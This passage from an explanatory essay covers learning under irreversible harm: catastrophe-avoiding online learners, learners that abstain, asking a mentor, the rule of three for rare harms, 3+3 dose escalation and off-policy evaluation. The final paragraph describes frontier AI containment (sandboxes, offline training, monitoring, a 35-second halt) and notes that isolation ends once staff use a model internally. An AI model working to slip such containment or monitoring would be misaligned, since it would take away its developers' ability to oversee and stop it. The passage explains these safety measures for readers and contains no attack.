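It also considers only one doctor. Thousands of others may face the same choice, and if they hear the results, a single patient can be one of the 100 in a worthwhile trial. But the patient who gets the new treatment still has a 55% chance instead of 60%, while other people benefit. Asking whether their gain can offset the patient's loss is the same as asking whether a limit should be cumulative or stage-wise. Arithmetic can't settle that question, but the patient can settle it by agreeing to take part. If nobody will ever face the same case again, even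 this reason for exploring disappears.

### When one mistake ends the run

Some learners make many decisions, any of which could cause irreversible harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. In its model, the reward in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds. A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding a catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one throughout 1,000 rounds.

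Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal. If the learner's average risk per round shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, it is 0.001 over a million rounds, and the chance of surviving them all is practically zero. The total additional risk has to go to zero as the run gets longer, which is the goal Plaut and co-authors set.

Without further assumptions, a learner can't achieve it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a wrong first step loses T − 1 in reward, and no learner can do better than guess. Unlike the app in the earlier impossibility argument, which could stay with A, the learner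 has no action it knows to be safe.

Some definitions of regret hide this kind of failure because they compare the learner with a good policy only in the states the learner reaches. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so a learner that goes there has no further regret by this measure. The 2025 paper instead starts the learner and its benchmark in the same state and lets each follow its own trajectory, so the learner's regret includes the loss from ending up in Hell.

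The paper groups approaches to this problem by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the learner has enough prior knowledge to avoid a catastrophe, or that it can get help. Methods that start each episode afresh, as researchers can with a toy car, make the first assumption.

### A learner that can abstain

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study a learner that cannot ask for help but can always do nothing. It already has a policy, such as a program that steers a delivery robot, which works well in familiar situations but behaves unpredictably in others. In each round, the learner observes a situation x, described by n numbers, and either follows the policy (commits) or does nothing (abstains).

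Abstaining always has a reward of 0 and gives the learner no information. Committing has an average reward of at most 1, with no lower limit, since one delivery can bring only a small gain but may cause a terrible accident. The most familiar situation is x = 0, where committing has a positive reward, and the distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so with L = 0.5 it can't be below −5 at a distance of 10.

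The first theorem concerns learners that always commit in the first round, as a bandit algorithm does if it begins by trying every action once. If the average distance ‖x‖ of the situations is infinite, any such learner has infinite expected regret when the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖. Abstaining would earn 0, so the first commit alone has an expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1. The expected regret is still infinite if the learner commits in the first round only with some fixed positive probability, or waits a fixed number of rounds before first committing.

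An average distance can be infinite even if most situations are familiar. Suppose half of all situations are more than 2 away, one in 100 is more than 100 away, and one in 10,000 is more than 10,000 away. Each time the distance doubles, situations at least that far away become half as common, so every doubling adds the same amount to the average. The average is finite if distances can't exceed some maximum. With a maximum of a million, it is only about 15, and the bound on the expected regret of the first commit is about 6.4 at L = 0.5. But one first commit in a million would lose about 500,000, a risk that an operator who looked only at the average would miss.

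Caution has limits too, as the second theorem shows. Every situation now lies at distance T, the number of rounds. In one world committing always earns 1, and in the other it earns 1 − LT. With T = 1,000 and L = 0.5, a single commit in the bad world costs 499, while never committing in the good world costs 1,000. The learner can't tell the worlds apart before its first commit. Its regret, averaged over the two worlds, is therefore at least about 250, and it grows in proportion to T. (The printed proof multiplies the smaller loss by the smaller of two probabilities, which could be zero. Taking the weighted average of the two losses repairs it.)

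This result depends on the distance growing with the length of the run. If every situation were 10 away however long the run lasted, the worst commit would lose 4, and the learner could find out which world it was in at a tolerable loss.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm takes both theorems into account:

1. It marks out a trusted region with a radius of ln T around the familiar point and always abstains outside it.
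2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and records the average reward of its commits in each cube.
3. It stops committing in a cube once even the most favourable estimate of the reward there is below zero. Until then, it commits whenever a situation falls in that cube.

The algorithm is cautious about unfamiliar situations and optimistic inside the trusted region, where it will try nearly everything at least once. With L = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the radius is 9.2 and a commit near the edge can lose about 4.6. With a million rounds, the radius is 13.8 and the possible loss is about 6.9. The algorithm allows worse mistakes in a longer run because it has more rounds to make up for them.

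That makes sense for an operator who adds up rewards, but the person harmed by a bad commit gains nothing from later rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run can offset any error. For a single round, the formula gives a radius of zero and the algorithm commits only in a cube that touches the familiar point, which agrees with the argument about the doctor and one patient.

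The regret is at most on the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The second term counts the situations outside the trusted region, where the learner abstains and may miss a reward. The first term grows quickly with the number of features. For a million rounds, its main factor is about 32,000 with two features, 316,000 with ten and 873,000 with a hundred. The logarithmic factor makes the bound much weaker. A learner that always abstains has regret of at most T, and with two features the first term falls below T only after about 10²⁰ rounds, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore shows that cautious learning is possible in principle, but its bound is too weak to be useful for a run of realistic length.

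Unlike many methods with a safe fallback, this one doesn't need a limit on the harm in one round or any known slack. But the learner must know L, the amount of noise and the length of the run, and the situations must come independently from one fixed distribution. As with SafeOpt, setting L too low makes the method unsafe.

### Asking a mentor

A learner can often do better than abstain if someone who knows what to do is available to help. Plaut and co-authors call this person a mentor, who might be a doctor supervising an AI surgeon or a backup driver in an autonomous car. In their 2024 model, the learner can ask the mentor about the current situation before it acts. It never observes the probability of a catastrophe, because in reality people see only whether one has occurred, so it learns about safety only from the mentor's answers.

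Plaut and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor, a learner's probability of a catastrophe can approach 1 if the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the learner can't use the mentor's answer about one section to infer the safe action in another.

In one such case, with figures chosen for illustration, a learner faces a million rounds across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, so the learner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

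Learning becomes possible if the mentor follows a policy from a class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way. The learner gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. At random times it asks the mentor what to do, and it uses the answers to update the weights. In each round, it uses the weights to choose an action, and it takes that action if the mentor chose it in a similar situation the learner has already asked about. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

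The weights keep the number of wrong actions small, and the comparison with earlier answers limits the harm each can do. The limit on harm relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's choice there. The 2025 paper extends the result to actions that change later states and improves the bound on the number of questions. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's without any resets.

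The table gives the main factors in the 2025 bounds for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the situations.

| Features of a situation | Questions to the mentor | Longer run needed to halve the additional risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 5 | 316,000 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |

With ten features, the learner still asks the mentor for help in more than half of all rounds. Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the learner existing data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover every kind of situation.

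The learner also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains an open problem. Two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm look similar and usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those two sizes, a learner that didn't know this would apply the answer for the smaller spot to the larger one without asking for help.

Finally, the guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in one run out of ten, a learner that does as well will too. A mentor also can't say much about an action that nobody has tried. Help may also come too late, for instance if a car's backup driver has two seconds to understand the situation. Liaw and Plaut add that a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, so they study abstaining.

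### Harms too rare to learn by trial

Rare harms are a problem even when a learner can run thousands of trials. If an action causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still about 3%.

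To rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000, a learner needs about 30,000 trials without harm. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year would need 150 years. If harm occurs once, the learner needs about 47,000 trials in total.

Running the test can also cause serious harm, especially if the true rate is high. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 trials cause three serious harms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average is 30 unless someone stops the test early. A small pilot study avoids most of this harm but can easily miss a rare one. If a treatment kills one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 100 patients has a 90% chance of seeing no deaths.

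Milder events can provide evidence sooner. If one in 100 near misses on the road becomes a crash, a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 trips corresponds to a near-miss rate of 1 in 100, which a tester can rule out after about 300 trips without a near miss. But the tester needs to know that ratio, and it may be different for a new kind of driver. An automated car might brake late less often than people do and still fail to see a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Plaut and colleagues mention learning from bad but survivable experiences as a possible way to be cautious without a mentor, but say their model doesn't include it.

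### Why medicine can experiment on patients

Medicine does explore on people, including with drugs that might kill them, so it would be wrong to say that nobody may learn by trial when harm is irreversible. An early trial of a new drug typically starts at a low dose, which the researchers choose from laboratory and animal data. A traditional design, called "3+3", then goes up in small steps:

1. Three patients receive the current dose.
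2. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose.
3. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a serious side effect.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the researchers stop increasing the dose and go back to a lower one.

The rule quickly stops a trial at very harmful doses but often lets moderately harmful ones pass. A dose that causes serious side effects in half of patients has a 17% chance of passing. The chance is 49% if the dose causes them in 30% of patients, and 91% if it causes them in 10%. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 almost never stops such a trial, so researchers have to look for it in much larger trials and after the drug is on sale.

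The patients know that the treatment is experimental, hear what is known about its risks, and may refuse or leave. An ethics committee reviews the plan before the trial. Participants in early cancer trials have often run out of standard treatments, so they give up less by trying a new one than the patient in the earlier example did.

Dose escalation still doesn't guarantee zero violations, because researchers expect to find the highest tolerable dose partly by seeing some patients not tolerate a higher one. It is defensible because participants have agreed to the risk and later patients may benefit. It also depends on harm increasing gradually with the dose and appearing before the next patient is treated. Late side effects make the procedure less protective, as the bortezomib data showed.

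A bandit that adjusts decisions about people usually has few of these safeguards. Users of an app don't normally know which of them are receiving an untested message. Consent and a stopping rule would remove part of the objection, but some decisions, such as performing a heart transplant, can't be tried in part first. In those cases the first patient takes the full risk, and only evidence from elsewhere can reduce it.

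### Alternatives to online exploration

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues call approaches that try all possible behaviours "fundamentally unsuitable" for high-stakes uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons. In their 2024 paper, they say that such applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there is no such mentor. This advice concerns irreparable errors, so it doesn't rule out trial and error by a bandit that picks headlines.

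Where online exploration is unsuitable, the simplest alternative is to decide on existing evidence, as the doctor in the first example does by comparing 60% with 55%. This approach exposes nobody to an action whose only advantage is what others may learn from it. However, the existing evidence may come from patients who differ from the one being treated, and a better treatment may go unused if nobody ever runs a proper trial.

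An organization with records of past decisions can estimate how a new policy would have done without using it on anyone. If the old policy π₀ chose among actions at random with known probabilities, a standard estimate of the new policy's average cost is

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where π is the new policy and yᵢ is the recorded cost of action aᵢ in context xᵢ. Suppose the app once sent C to a random 1% of 100,000 users, and 250 of those 1,000 opted out. For a policy that always sends C, each of these records counts 100 times, because C was that rare. The estimate is 250 × 100/100,000 = 0.25, the correct opt-out rate.

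The method can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took, and it needs a lot of data for rare actions. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time, getting the 30,000 harmless trials needed for the rule of three would take three million records. People's past decisions are harder to use because the probability that they would choose each action is usually unknown. If doctors gave a drug mostly to their healthier patients, the records will make the drug look safer than it is.

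A learning system can try a dangerous action in a simulator as often as necessary. This is especially useful for rare harms, since 30,000 simulated landings may take an afternoon. But a fault the designers didn't know about won't occur in the simulator, however many trials they run. Plaut and colleagues similarly object to training only in the laboratory, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations the laboratory didn't contain.

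A person can make the decision instead, perhaps with a program's prediction as one piece of evidence. This can help even when the person is no more accurate than the program, because a doctor can order another scan or ask what the patient wants before doing anything irreversible, whereas a bandit can only choose from a fixed list of actions. The person needs enough time to do this. Someone who must approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each and will probably accept most of them unread.

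As with the zero dose, abstaining protects people only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of dying without an operation. The best estimate of the risk of dying from the operation is 2%, but the data are consistent with a risk as high as 8%. A pessimistic rule that treats waiting as the safe action rejects the operation, although on the best estimate waiting more than doubles the patient's risk of death. A fair comparison has to include the harm of waiting, which Liaw and Plaut's model sets to zero.

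Developers of advanced AI agents can also restrict what an agent can reach, so that it doesn't learn the limit by breaking it. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm at this stage. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, monitors them, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Containment protects the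 outside world only while the barriers hold, and the strictest isolation ends when employees start using a model for their work. The model then gains access to the internet and to OpenAI's source code, and the company relies more on alignment and monitoring.
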